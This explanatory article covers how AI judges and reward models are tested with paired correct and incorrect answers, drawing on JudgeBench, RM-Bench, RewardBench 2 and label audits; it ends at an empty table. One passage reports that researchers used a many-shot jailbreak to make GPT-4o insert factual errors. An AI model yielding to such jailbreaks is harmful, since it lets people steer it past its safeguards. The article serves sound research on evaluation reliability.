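# Testing AI judges with pairs of correct and incorrect answers

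## What it means to validate a judge

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers. Given a question and one or more answers, usually written by other language models, it either scores a single answer or chooses between two. Developers turned to judges because human raters are slow and costly, and because no simple program can grade an essay or a piece of advice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of the method, including a variant in which the judge also sees a reference solution. In reference-free judging, the judge has no such solution and must rely on what it can work out from the question and the answers.

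*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes three common uses of AI judges. Developers use them to rank models, by having two models answer the same questions and counting how often the judge prefers each one's answer. They also use judges for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many solutions to one problem and the user gets the one that the judge ranks highest. Lastly, a judge's verdicts can serve as rewards in training, which push a model towards more answers of the kind the judge preferred. The effect of a mistake depends on the use. In a ranking, random errors may average out over enough questions. In best-of-N selection, a wrong verdict discards a correct answer that the model had already found, and in training it reinforces a wrong one.

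For training, developers often replace the prompted judge with a reward model. This is a language model trained further on preference data (records of which answers people or other models preferred). It gives each answer a separate numerical score, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. The same pairs of answers can therefore test both reward models and prompted judges, and Tan and colleagues tested both on their pairs.

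The test is simple to describe, though its result is harder to interpret. Researchers take questions that have an answer key, meaning an independent way to tell whether an answer is correct, such as a stored solution or programs that check code. They hide the key from the judge, show it one correct and one incorrect answer, and count how often it prefers the correct one.

### Criterion, consistency and construct

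Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for validating a judge while testing people. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a criterion-oriented study, in which the investigator gives subjects a test, independently measures the quality of interest in the same subjects, and computes the correlation between the two. For example, scores on a block-manipulation test may predict something an employer cares about, even if the job involves no blocks. The independent measure is called the criterion, and criterion validity is the degree to which a measurement agrees with it. When the test is a judge, the answers take the place of the subjects, the verdicts take the place of the test scores, and the answer key is the criterion.

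Some fields set a numerical threshold for validity. *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024) rates a health questionnaire's criterion validity as sufficient if it correlates at 0.70 or more with a gold standard, or reaches an AUC of at least 0.70. For a judge, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. There is no particular reason to think that a threshold that suits patient questionnaires would also suit a judge whose verdicts train another model.

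Reliability is consistency, and a consistent judge can still be wrong. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines a single rater's reliability as the agreement among that rater's repeated scorings of the same work. A judge that always picked the longer answer would return the same verdict on every run and in either order of presentation, but it would be wrong whenever the shorter answer was correct. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to the prompt of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5%. They decided against making the longer prompt their default, partly because high consistency may not mean high accuracy.

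A team needs labels to learn how often its judge is right. Some reliability statistics are attractive because they don't require labels, but they can't replace them. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-point checklists, then computed KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts for the 180 answers with usable output, and 0.5231 on the true verdicts, which contained no errors. Zhu also simulated judges with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and changed only how widely the answers varied in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A coefficient of 0.52 would therefore mostly reflect the collection of answers rather than the judge.

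Researchers turn to construct validity when no available criterion is good enough. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. No single observation defines that trait, so the investigator derives several predictions from the theory of anxiety and checks them. Scores should correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, differ between diagnostic groups, and be almost unrelated to social class. Each result that fits supports the interpretation a little, and failed predictions count against it.

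One of these checks is known-groups validation, in which the investigator takes two groups that should differ on the trait and tests whether their scores differ. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitudes towards the church, which Thurstone and Chave validated by showing that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. The scale was meant to measure attitudes, not attendance, but its validity would have been in serious doubt if it had failed to separate the groups. Health researchers use the same check and specify the expected difference in advance, as in *Measuring carer quality of life in Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, a review of questionnaires for carers.

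The paired test works much like this. Its groups are correct and incorrect answers, and the prediction, fixed in advance, is that the judge will rate the correct ones higher. Pairing adds some control, since both answers respond to the same question and its topic and difficulty cannot explain a difference in their scores. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a scale which splits the groups too cleanly is suspect, because some people who stay at home on Sundays think well of the church. A judge of correctness, by contrast, should split its groups perfectly. But a clean split is still suspect if the incorrect answers also happen to be shorter or clumsier, because a judge can then separate the groups without checking whether the answers are correct.

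### The missing key

People want AI judges for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a research summary is fair to its sources, whether a new argument holds up, or whether a legal memo has missed something. If there were a key, checking answers against it would be simpler than using a judge. Without one, nobody can compute the judge's accuracy on those questions. This limit applies to measurement in general. *Systematic review of measurement properties of methods for objectively assessing masticatory performance*, a dental review of ways to measure chewing, mentions that researchers can assess criterion validity only when a gold standard is available.

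The paired test measures criterion validity on substitute questions. If a judge picks the correct answer in 80% of pairs from mathematics competitions, then 80% is its accuracy on pairs of that kind, and the figure needs no further interpretation. Using that figure to justify trusting the judge on research summaries assumes that it has a general ability to tell sound answers from unsound ones. That ability is a construct, and one correlation with one criterion does not establish a construct. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same gap in clinical practice. A test may predict how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, and this use requires no theory of what the test measures. A counsellor, however, has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test, and must rely on a broader idea of what it measures. Anyone who relies on a judge for unverifiable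 questions likewise needs both the score and an argument that it reflects a general ability.

### Why agreement with people is a weak substitute

When there is no answer key, the natural standard is human judgment. Zheng and colleagues used it with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes on first-turn answers 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% expected by chance.

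Human votes are a proper criterion for predicting what people like, which was the aim of MT-Bench. But 85% agreement with those votes is not good evidence that GPT-4 can tell right from wrong. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. When it first solved each problem separately and then saw its own solution while grading, it failed in 3 of 20. Twenty trials is a small number, but GPT-4 had a 70% failure rate in the first test despite its high agreement with human votes.

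Tan and colleagues argue that human votes are unreliable when answers are hard to check. Raters with limited time and no special training cannot reliably check an intricate proof or a long program, so they may favour whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. The paper supports this more by argument than by measurement, but MT-Bench offers some indirect evidence. Whenever a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the researchers showed the rater that verdict. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. They may have missed something at first, or a fluent explanation may have swayed them. Either way, their votes were not stable enough to serve as an answer key.

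It is also unclear whether different studies ask people the same thing. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that a correlation with human scores validates a judge only if the human scores are valid. They give the example of SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. Its annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 under a written definition. Later studies had judges rate fluency from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, sometimes under a different definition or none, and still used the old human scores as the standard.

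Judges and people may also make the same mistakes. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets. On graded ratings, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts and language models both respond to surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. They also acknowledge that a judge can look well aligned with its human raters because similar biases affect both. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is very different from the similarly named JudgeBench of Tan and colleagues. JUDGE-BENCH measures agreement with human annotations, so GPT-4o's average correlation of 0.50 on its graded datasets does not estimate how often that model recognises a correct answer.

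Agreement with people also limits what a test can show. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) object in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that the usual measures can show whether a model matches human raters but never whether it is better than they are. Suppose that raters pick the correct answer in 70% of a hard set of pairs. A judge that is always right will agree with them 70% of the time, while a judge that makes the same choices as the raters, mistakes included, will agree with them 100% of the time, so ranking the two by agreement puts the worse judge first.

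Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It then gave more consistent melting points than touch could, and a physical theory explained why mercury expands. After that, agreement with the human sense mattered little. An AI judge could likewise come to be trusted over its human raters, but only with evidence that doesn't come from those raters. An answer key is the most straightforward evidence of this kind.

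### Which answer is the better one

An answer key identifies the correct answer, but calling that answer better requires a further premise. Tan and colleagues supply one by ranking three criteria. An answer must first follow the instruction. Among answers that do, the factually and logically correct one is better. Style, which is a matter of the reader's taste, decides only between answers that are equal on the first two criteria. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true, but a judge should rank it below "Barcelona", which is false but attempts to answer the question. "Madrid" would rank above both, even if it were worded curtly.

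This order is a stipulation about what judges should value, and applying it strictly gives odd results. Someone who asks for a one-sentence answer would surely prefer two correct sentences to one wrong sentence, but the order ranks the wrong sentence higher. Such cases matter little for the paired test, which needs only the part of the order that puts correctness above style when both answers address the question. Few people who ask a factual question would dispute that part.

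Instruction following, the first criterion in that order, had its own paired test a year earlier. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other departs from it. They criticized earlier tests for using labels that recorded taste. They slightly overstate this problem by comparing MT-Bench's 63% human agreement with a chance rate of 50%. The 63% includes ties, so the right comparison is 33%. They inspected every LLMBar pair and changed or discarded those without an objectively better output. On a sample of 80 pairs, two experts who had not seen the labels agreed 94% of the time.

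In 319 of the pairs, the adversarial set, the wrong output tends to be the more attractive one. Zeng and colleagues made some of these by pairing a weak model's response to the instruction with a more polished response to a similar but different instruction. GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose correctly in 93.5% of the 100 ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones, and the best prompt raised the latter figure to 82.8%. Two reward models chose correctly in only 31.1% and 38.0% of the adversarial pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they gave higher scores to polished outputs. Strong and weak judges had scored much alike on MT-Bench and two similar collections of human votes, but their scores differed widely on LLMBar. Part of that difference arises because Zeng and colleagues kept only adversarial candidates that judges built on ChatGPT had misjudged, which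 lowers ChatGPT's score in particular.

LLMBar's labels still depend on people reading carefully to see which output followed the instruction. That works for instructions but would not work for a competition math problem, where a careful reader may be unable to tell which of two long solutions is right. Tan and colleagues therefore took the labels for JudgeBench's 350 pairs from existing answer keys.

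## Building the answer pairs

An answer key shows which answers are correct, but the test also needs incorrect answers that could fool a judge. Tan and colleagues took theirs from a language model's ordinary mistakes. They had one model attempt each question several times, graded the attempts against the key, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The method works for any set of questions whose answers can be checked.

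### JudgeBench step by step

The questions have to be hard, because a strong model rarely gets easy ones wrong. Tan and colleagues used three existing collections. MMLU-Pro contains 12,032 college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines, including physics and law, with up to ten options each. LiveBench provided logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Its maintainers add new questions every month, so the questions are less likely to be in a model's training data. LiveCodeBench provided programming problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces.

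OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered each question k times. The researchers drew 100 questions from each MMLU-Pro discipline. They counted 7,000 answers to those 1,400 questions, which implies that k was 5.

Tan and colleagues checked each MMLU-Pro and LiveBench answer in two ways. For MMLU-Pro, they prompted GPT-4o to end its answer by writing the letter of its choice five times in a row, and a program searched for that string and compared it with the answer key. Separately, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, read the question, the answer and the key, and decided whether the answer gave the right option. They discarded every answer on which the two checks disagreed.

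One such answer concerned the muscles that move the jaw. GPT-4o chose the right option, I, but wrote "IIIIi" at the end. The program found no match, but GPT-4o-mini accepted the answer. If the researchers had used only the program, they might have labeled this answer incorrect and paired it with a properly formatted one. Both would have named the right muscle, and a judge could have told them apart only by the typo.

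The checks disagreed on 2.3% of GPT-4o's answers to MMLU-Pro, or about 160 of 7,000. Removing even this small share matters because a single typo would make GPT-4o's results look mixed on a question it otherwise always answers correctly, and only 347 of the 1,400 questions had mixed results.

Tan and colleagues dropped every question that GPT-4o had answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time, because a pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer. From the remaining MMLU-Pro questions, they picked 11 pairs at random in each discipline, which gave 154 knowledge pairs. Another 98 reasoning pairs and 56 mathematics pairs came from LiveBench, and 42 coding pairs came from LiveCodeBench, for a total of 350. (An appendix to the paper gives 46 mathematics pairs, but only 56 fits the total.) Knowledge questions make up 44% of the set and coding questions 12%, so the overall score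 depends much more on exam knowledge than on programming. To check whether 154 knowledge pairs were enough, the researchers also built a set of 770, and six judges came out in the same order on both.

### One question from start to finish

One question that Tan and colleagues print is about a noisy communication channel, whose output is the input signal plus random noise. The noise has a power of 1, and the output may have a power of at most 2. The task is to find how many bits the channel can carry per use.

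The standard formula for capacity is ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. Signal and noise are independent, so their powers add up to the power of the output, which is limited to 2. The noise has a power of 1, which leaves 1 for the signal, so the capacity is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, matching the answer key. GPT-4o produced both this answer and an incorrect one, ½ log₂ 3 (about 0.79 bits), which comes from the easy mistake of reading the limit of 2 as the power of the signal.

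Suppose that a generator answers this question eight times, that 0.5 is option C, and that 0.79 is option F. The eight answers might look like this:

| Answers | Reasoning | Ending | Program | Second model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Signal power 1, so 0.5 bits | CCCCC | Correct | Correct | Keep as correct |
| 4 | Signal power 1, so 0.5 bits | CCCCc | Incorrect | Correct | Discard |
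| 5, 6, 7 | Signal power 2, so 0.79 bits | FFFFF | Incorrect | Incorrect | Keep as incorrect |
| 8 | Forgets the ½, so 1 bit | HHHHH | Incorrect | Incorrect | Keep as incorrect |

Three correct and four incorrect answers remain, which allows 12 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Drawing one answer at random from each group might select answers 2 and 6. The finished item consists of the question, those two answers, and a record that answer 2 is better. A judge that confuses output power with signal power will probably choose answer 6.

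Because the incorrect answer is drawn at random, the generator's most common mistake on a question is the one most likely to end up in the test. Here, three of the four incorrect answers contain the same confusion, so the pair has a 75% chance of testing for it and a 25% chance of testing for the forgotten ½.

### Which mistakes get through

The rule about mixed results favours some questions over others. If the generator answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts include at least one success and one failure is

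1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the generator answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that five attempts include both a correct and an incorrect answer is 94% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.9, and 5% when p is 0.99. A question that the generator almost always gets wrong is as unlikely to yield a pair as one it almost always gets right, so the pairs come mainly from questions the generator answers inconsistently.

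A misconception that shows up on every attempt never enters the test, because there is no correct answer to pair with the incorrect ones. A judge built on the same model would presumably share the misconception, so the test may leave out the errors that the judge is least able to catch. More attempts would help somewhat. If the generator answers a question correctly 1% of the time, five attempts have a 5% chance of producing both correct and incorrect answers, and 100 attempts have a 63% chance.

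A correct answer that turns up rarely may be a lucky guess. The MMLU-Pro prompt told GPT-4o to take its best guess if it could not work out the answer, and a random guess among ten options is right one time in ten. Checking against the answer key ensures that one answer in each pair ends with the right option and the other does not, but it does not test the reasoning in either answer.

The rule also yields fewer pairs as generators improve. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outscored GPT-4o as a judge on JudgeBench, had mixed results on only 233 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 347 for GPT-4o. A team that wants the subtler mistakes of a stronger model will need harder questions or many more of them.

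### Why one model writes both answers

Tan and colleagues chose not to collect answers from many models and pair any correct one with any incorrect one, although that would be easier. They had three reasons. First, a weak model's mistakes may be too obvious to test a good judge. Second, models have recognisable styles, so a judge might learn that the more polished answer is usually right. Third, judges tend to favour answers they wrote themselves, which would distort the result whenever the judge had written only one answer in the pair.

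Using one model to write both answers largely removed the difference in average length. JudgeBench's correct answers average 562.29 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and its incorrect answers average 561.16. A judge that always chose the longer answer would gain little from this difference, although the two answers in a pair can still differ in length.

There is some evidence that mixing answers from different models does less harm than Tan and colleagues feared. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a reward-model test of 1,865 items, most with one correct answer among four. For the factual questions, they compared items whose four answers all came from one model with items that mixed models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. The comparison covers only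 factual questions and mostly concerns reward models, so it doesn't show that a prompted judge comparing two competition proofs would ignore their style.

Malik and colleagues found a form of self-preference in reward models. Each one ranked the answers of the language model it was built on slightly higher than other reward models did. They therefore drew answers from 20 different models, so that no single reward model would benefit much. Tan and colleagues instead solved the problem by having one model write both answers in a pair, so a judge's preference for that model cannot help it choose between them.

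### The cost to the generator

Using a single generator creates a different bias, because the pairs come from questions that model answers unreliably and so should be unusually hard for it to judge. Tan and colleagues checked for this by repeating the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator. This produced 270 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 51 on reasoning, 34 on mathematics and 31 on coding.

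Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% of its own. A judgment counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer with the two answers in either order, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Part of that 19.5-point drop occurred because Claude's pairs were harder in general, not because the judge was assessing its own work. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's. That was still the best score on Claude's pairs of any judge that Tan and colleagues compared.

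To roughly separate the effect of harder pairs from that of judging one's own work, suppose that Claude's pairs are d points harder for every judge, and that a judge loses h points on pairs it wrote. Claude's drop is then d + h = 19.5, and GPT-4o's is d − h = 2.7. Solving gives d = 11.1 and h = 8.4, so a little over half of Claude's drop comes from harder pairs and the rest from the handicap on its own work. The calculation assumes that the handicap is the same for both models, and with a few hundred pairs in each set, the estimates could easily be off by several points. The different mix of subjects explains almost none of the drop. If GPT-4o's pairs had the same mix as Claude's, Claude's score on them would still be about 64%.

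Programming pairs show a similar pattern. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used several generators, with both answers in a pair coming from the same one. When judges saw the full responses, 12 of them averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.4% on programs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 65.4% on programs by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three generators were also among the judges. Measured against the average judge, each did worst on its own programs, by about 3 to 7 points compared with the other two sets. When judges saw only the code, the gap was about 1.5 to 4 points. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction.

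The choice of generator can move a judge's score by more than 10 points, even when the method stays the same. A team that wants to rank several judges should leave the generator out of the ranking, or repeat the comparison with pairs from a second generator. Tan and colleagues argue that the bias affects only the generator's own score, so the other judges can still be compared fairly. That seems roughly right for unrelated models, but a smaller model from the same company could miss some of the same errors as the generator.

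### Unit tests and other checking programs

For programming, the answer key is a set of unit tests. Each test runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Jiang and colleagues made 5,352 pairs of three kinds from 1,055 LiveCodeBench contest problems.

In 2,103 pairs, the judge sees two programs written for the same problem, one that passes every test and one that fails at least one. For another 2,409 pairs, the researchers gave a model a faulty program and its error message, asked for a fix, and paired a repair that worked with one that did not. The last 840 pairs contain test cases, for which a model read the problem and an input and had to work out the correct output. The two test cases in each of these pairs have different inputs, and one input may be much easier to work through than the other, which weakens the control that pairing normally provides.

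If the unit tests are right, a program that fails any of them is wrong, but a program that passes them all may still have faults the tests don't cover. The "correct" label is therefore only as reliable as the tests. An "incorrect" program may work on nearly every input, since a single failure is enough to earn that label. The resulting pairs over-represent mistakes that produce wrong output on contest problems, such as a mishandled edge case, and leave out faults that contest tests don't check, such as a security hole or code that nobody else could maintain.

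Programs can also check whether an answer follows an instruction. Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each of 160 user requests, such as answering without the letter u. A program then identified one answer that met the constraint and three that did not. All four came from the same model. Otherwise, a judge might have to choose between a poor answer that meets the constraint and an excellent one that does not, and it isn't clear which the judge should prefer.

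Even with one model, a constraint can make the answer worse. Malik and colleagues removed the strictest constraints, such as a rule that each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet, and checked every remaining item by hand. The program guarantees that the constraint was met, but the claim that the answer is better depends on the manual check. These items over-represent instructions that are easy to state as a rule and cannot include others, such as a request to be tactful.

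### Errors added on purpose

Most open-ended questions have no stored solution or tests, but a researcher can still make a pair by taking a good answer and adding errors to it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used this method for the chat portion of *RM-Bench*, a test for reward models. They had GPT-4o answer 519 prompts about factual matters, then used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt full of examples of unwanted behaviour, to get it to put factual errors into its answers. Human annotators checked that each original was accurate and that each altered version was not, and the researchers dropped the prompt if either check failed. The paper gives the number of remaining items as 183 in its text but 129 in its table of statistics.

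The error can be as small as one word. In one pair, the correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the incorrect answer changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct version 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect version raised its score to 4.66.

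To separate this effect of style from the effect of content, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every answer as a short summary, as detailed plain text, and as detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Three versions of each answer give nine comparisons per prompt, including some in which the incorrect answer is longer and better formatted. The rest of RM-Bench consists of 228 coding and 529 mathematics items, which use repeated sampling from GPT-4o much as JudgeBench does, and 441 safety items, which pair an appropriate response with a needless refusal or a harmful reply.

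Error injection makes a known change that worsens an answer, so it doesn't require a complete answer key. But the original has to be sound and the change has to be a real error, which is why the human checks matter. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) lists error injection among the sources of wrong labels in published tests. The method also over-represents errors that a model produces when asked for them, such as a swapped term or a false detail, and seldom produces a flawed assumption that shapes the whole answer.

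Asking for errors can also change the length of an answer. In RM-Bench's chat items, the detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when incorrect. In its mathematics items, where the mistakes occurred naturally, the averages are 500 and 504.

Malik and colleagues compared natural errors with induced ones. For the 475 factual items in RewardBench 2, they collected some wrong answers that models gave without being told to make mistakes, and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models did worst on items whose wrong answers were all natural, which Malik and colleagues take to suggest that reward models are good at detecting induced errors.

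That may be right, but other explanations are possible. Natural errors tend to occur on hard questions, whereas a model can insert an error into its answer to an easy one. Labels may also be less reliable for natural errors, since someone has to find them, and wrong labels would lower the scores too. Whichever explanation is right, a high score on injected errors alone is weak evidence that a judge will catch the mistakes that models make unprompted. Malik and colleagues still kept both kinds, with slightly more injected errors than natural ones, because natural errors alone would have given them too few items.

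### Labels from votes, other judges and people

User requests rarely come with an answer key, so Malik and colleagues also had to create their own labels. For 183 mathematics items, they sampled five answers from each of several models and treated the most common final answer as correct. A small language model graded the answers against it, and the researchers then checked every item by hand. When most models make the same mistake, voting labels that mistake as correct. A manual check can remove such an item, but the set will still overrepresent mistakes that only a minority of answers contain.

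The labels on the factual items are less certain to be correct. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four. The researchers discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of them, and spot-checked the rest. The answer key therefore mostly reflects the shared judgments of two models, and the items over-represent errors that both could already detect. A new judge with similar strengths and weaknesses will score better on these items than it should.

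The remaining parts of RewardBench 2 use different methods. For 450 safety items, GPT-4o applied written rules about when a model should refuse, and people verified the results. Another 495 items set a normal answer against answers to slightly different questions, much as LLMBar does. For these, the researchers verified the method rather than each item. The last 102 items have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. They test whether a reward model ranks every correct answer above the incorrect ones without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

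Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, needed to rank answers that differ in more than correctness. Their test, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries based on documents that the judge can also read. They applied four criteria in a fixed order. First, an answer should refuse if, and only if, the documents do not contain the information. Second, it should make only claims that the documents support. Third, it should be complete, and fourth, it should be concise. The pairs are divided into eight sets of about 250. Each set tests one criterion, and the two answers in a pair are meant to be equal on the earlier criteria.

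That order is a choice, but it resembles people's preferences. Xu and colleagues looked at 411 pairs of summaries that people had rated. The preferred summary was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, left out less in 89%, and contained less irrelevant material in 74%.

All the summary pairs come from existing human ratings. Xu and colleagues chose summaries whose ratings differed clearly on one criterion, so the accuracy of the labels depends on how careful the original raters were. Choosing clear differences makes the labels more reliable, but it over-represents flaws that a human reader noticed and leaves out pairs with similar ratings.

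Many of the question-answering pairs instead use answers altered by a language model. The model wrote an unjustified refusal, added claims the documents did not support, or left out important passages and padded the rest. These pairs over-represent whatever flaw the alteration prompt described. Pairs whose documents do not contain the answer have a firmer basis, because a refusal is then right and any substantive answer is unsupported, whichever model wrote it.

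The conciseness pairs are harder to interpret because a judge could do very well on them by always choosing the shorter answer. The model made good answers worse by inserting quotations from the documents. With some human-rated pairs included, the worse answers average 281 tokens and the better ones 116. For the completeness pairs, Xu and colleagues told the model to keep the length about the same. The incomplete answers are slightly longer, at 113 tokens against 98, so a judge that preferred longer answers would tend to get these pairs wrong.

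## Checking the pairs for wrong labels and shortcuts

A pair's label depends on the answer key, the program that compares answers with the key, and the assumption that one of the two answers is better. Land and Bikel audited JudgeBench and six other tests and found cases where each of these failed. Even a correctly labelled pair is a poor test if a judge can pick out the correct answer by something superficial, such as its length.

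### How a pair gets the wrong label

Some errors come from the source dataset. In one JudgeBench question, a hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 metres, and the task is to find the length of the prey's path along the curve y = 180 − x²/45. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the key gives 198.7. Land and Bikel traced the mistake to MMLU-Pro, from which Tan and colleagues took the question and its key. The error arose there when a language model wrote extra options to turn a calculus exercise into a ten-option question.

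Both answers in the hawk pair set up the right integral and then guess its value, one at 198.7 and the other at 202.7. Both values are wrong, but the first is labeled correct even though the second is closer. A judge that worked out the integral and picked the closer answer would lose the point.

Adding options can also give a second defensible answer to a question whose key was correct. In another pair, the question is how a virus most commonly kills a cell. The original question had four options, and its key was apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. When the question was expanded to ten options, one of the new ones was that the cell bursts as the virus multiplies, which is about as well supported. One answer in the pair picks apoptosis and the other picks bursting, so the key marks a defensible answer as wrong.

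Other errors come from the checker. A program that checks only the final answer will pass any response that ends with the correct one, even if the reasoning is wrong. In a puzzle about cutting two triangles, the answer labelled better contradicts itself on whether the cut splits neither triangle or both, but ends with the correct count of four pieces. The other answer reaches the same count with sound reasoning, so the label marks the worse answer as better. Likewise, a JavaScript program in RM-Bench passed its unit tests even though it returned only one of the two numbers the task required.

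Faulty reasoning in the answer labeled correct is less of a problem when the other answer is wrong. The label still identifies the correct final answer, but a judge that agrees with it may not have chosen the better argument.

Tan and colleagues' second check, which used GPT-4o-mini, missed at least one formatting error. In one mathematics pair, the points (d, −d) and (12 − d, 2d − 6) lie on a circle centred at the origin, and the task is to find the sum of the possible values of d. The points are equally far from the origin, so d² − 16d + 60 = 0, which gives d = 6 or 10 and a sum of 16, option E. Both answers give the right letter, but neither writes it exactly five times, as the instructions require. The pair still has a recorded winner, although neither answer is better on correctness or format.

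Some questions have more than one defensible answer. For the geometric mean of 8 and −10, one answer gives the complex number 4i√5 and the other says the mean is undefined, which is the usual convention for real numbers. Only the first matches the answer key. In one coding pair, the label mostly reflects which libraries were installed. The failing program used a library that the test environment lacked, while the passing program is so slow that it would probably exceed the contest site's time limit.

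### Finding label errors in the judges' verdicts

Checking thousands of pairs by hand takes a lot of work, so Land and Bikel looked for suspicious patterns in models' verdicts. They had 114 models from 2023 to 2026, six of them reward models, judge 20,986 items from the seven tests. The results form a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a mark wherever the model chose the answer labeled correct.

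They analysed the table with item response theory, a set of statistical methods from exam design. These methods use candidates' right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each candidate is and how each question behaves. Here the candidates are models, and a "right" answer is a verdict that matches the label. For each item, a curve gives the probability P that a model of ability θ will match the label:

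P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half where θ = b. The four parameters describe the item:

- b is its difficulty.
- a is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones.
- c is the probability that a very weak model matches the label, which is about one half on a pair if the model guesses.
- d is the probability that a very strong model matches the label, called the ceiling.

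Simpler versions of the theory fix d at 1, because a strong enough candidate should always get a question right. This assumption fails when the label is wrong, because the strongest models will then tend to disagree with the label.

Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and refitted the other three parameters each time. Stronger models are more likely to choose the recorded answer if the ceiling is 1, and less likely if it is 0. The table shows both curves for a made-up pair with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, on a scale where the average model has ability 0.

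| Ability of the model | Chance of matching the label, ceiling 1 | Chance of matching the label, ceiling 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 56% | 44% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 94% | 6% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |

Suppose four models with these abilities judge the pair and only the weakest agrees with the label. The first curve gives that outcome a probability of less than 0.0001, and the second gives it about 0.31, so the label is probably wrong. Land and Bikel's score for an item is the difference between the log-likelihoods of the two fits, averaged over the models. A positive score flags the item.

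The method tells hard items from mislabelled ones by looking at the best models' answers. Many models disagree with the recorded answer in both cases, but the best models choose it when the item is hard and agree on the other answer when the label is wrong. Wrong labels could distort the estimates of model ability that this comparison relies on. To limit this, Land and Bikel first estimated abilities from 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better, then held those estimates fixed.

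The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could fit. To measure its precision, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh several strong models' opinions of each item and classify the label as correct, wrong or subjective. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. Among all flagged items, 81% had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

That 3% comes from a much larger group, so it amounts to roughly 550 bad items that the method missed, compared with about 710 that it caught. By this estimate, the audit found a little over half of the problems, so a pair that passes may still be flawed.

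Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label was much simpler and did almost as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Counting rejections by all the models lowered the precision to 73.5%, presumably because weak models also reject many correct labels.

### What the audit found in JudgeBench

| Category | Pairs in JudgeBench | Pairs in the audit | Pairs fitted | Pairs flagged |
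|---|---|---|---|---|
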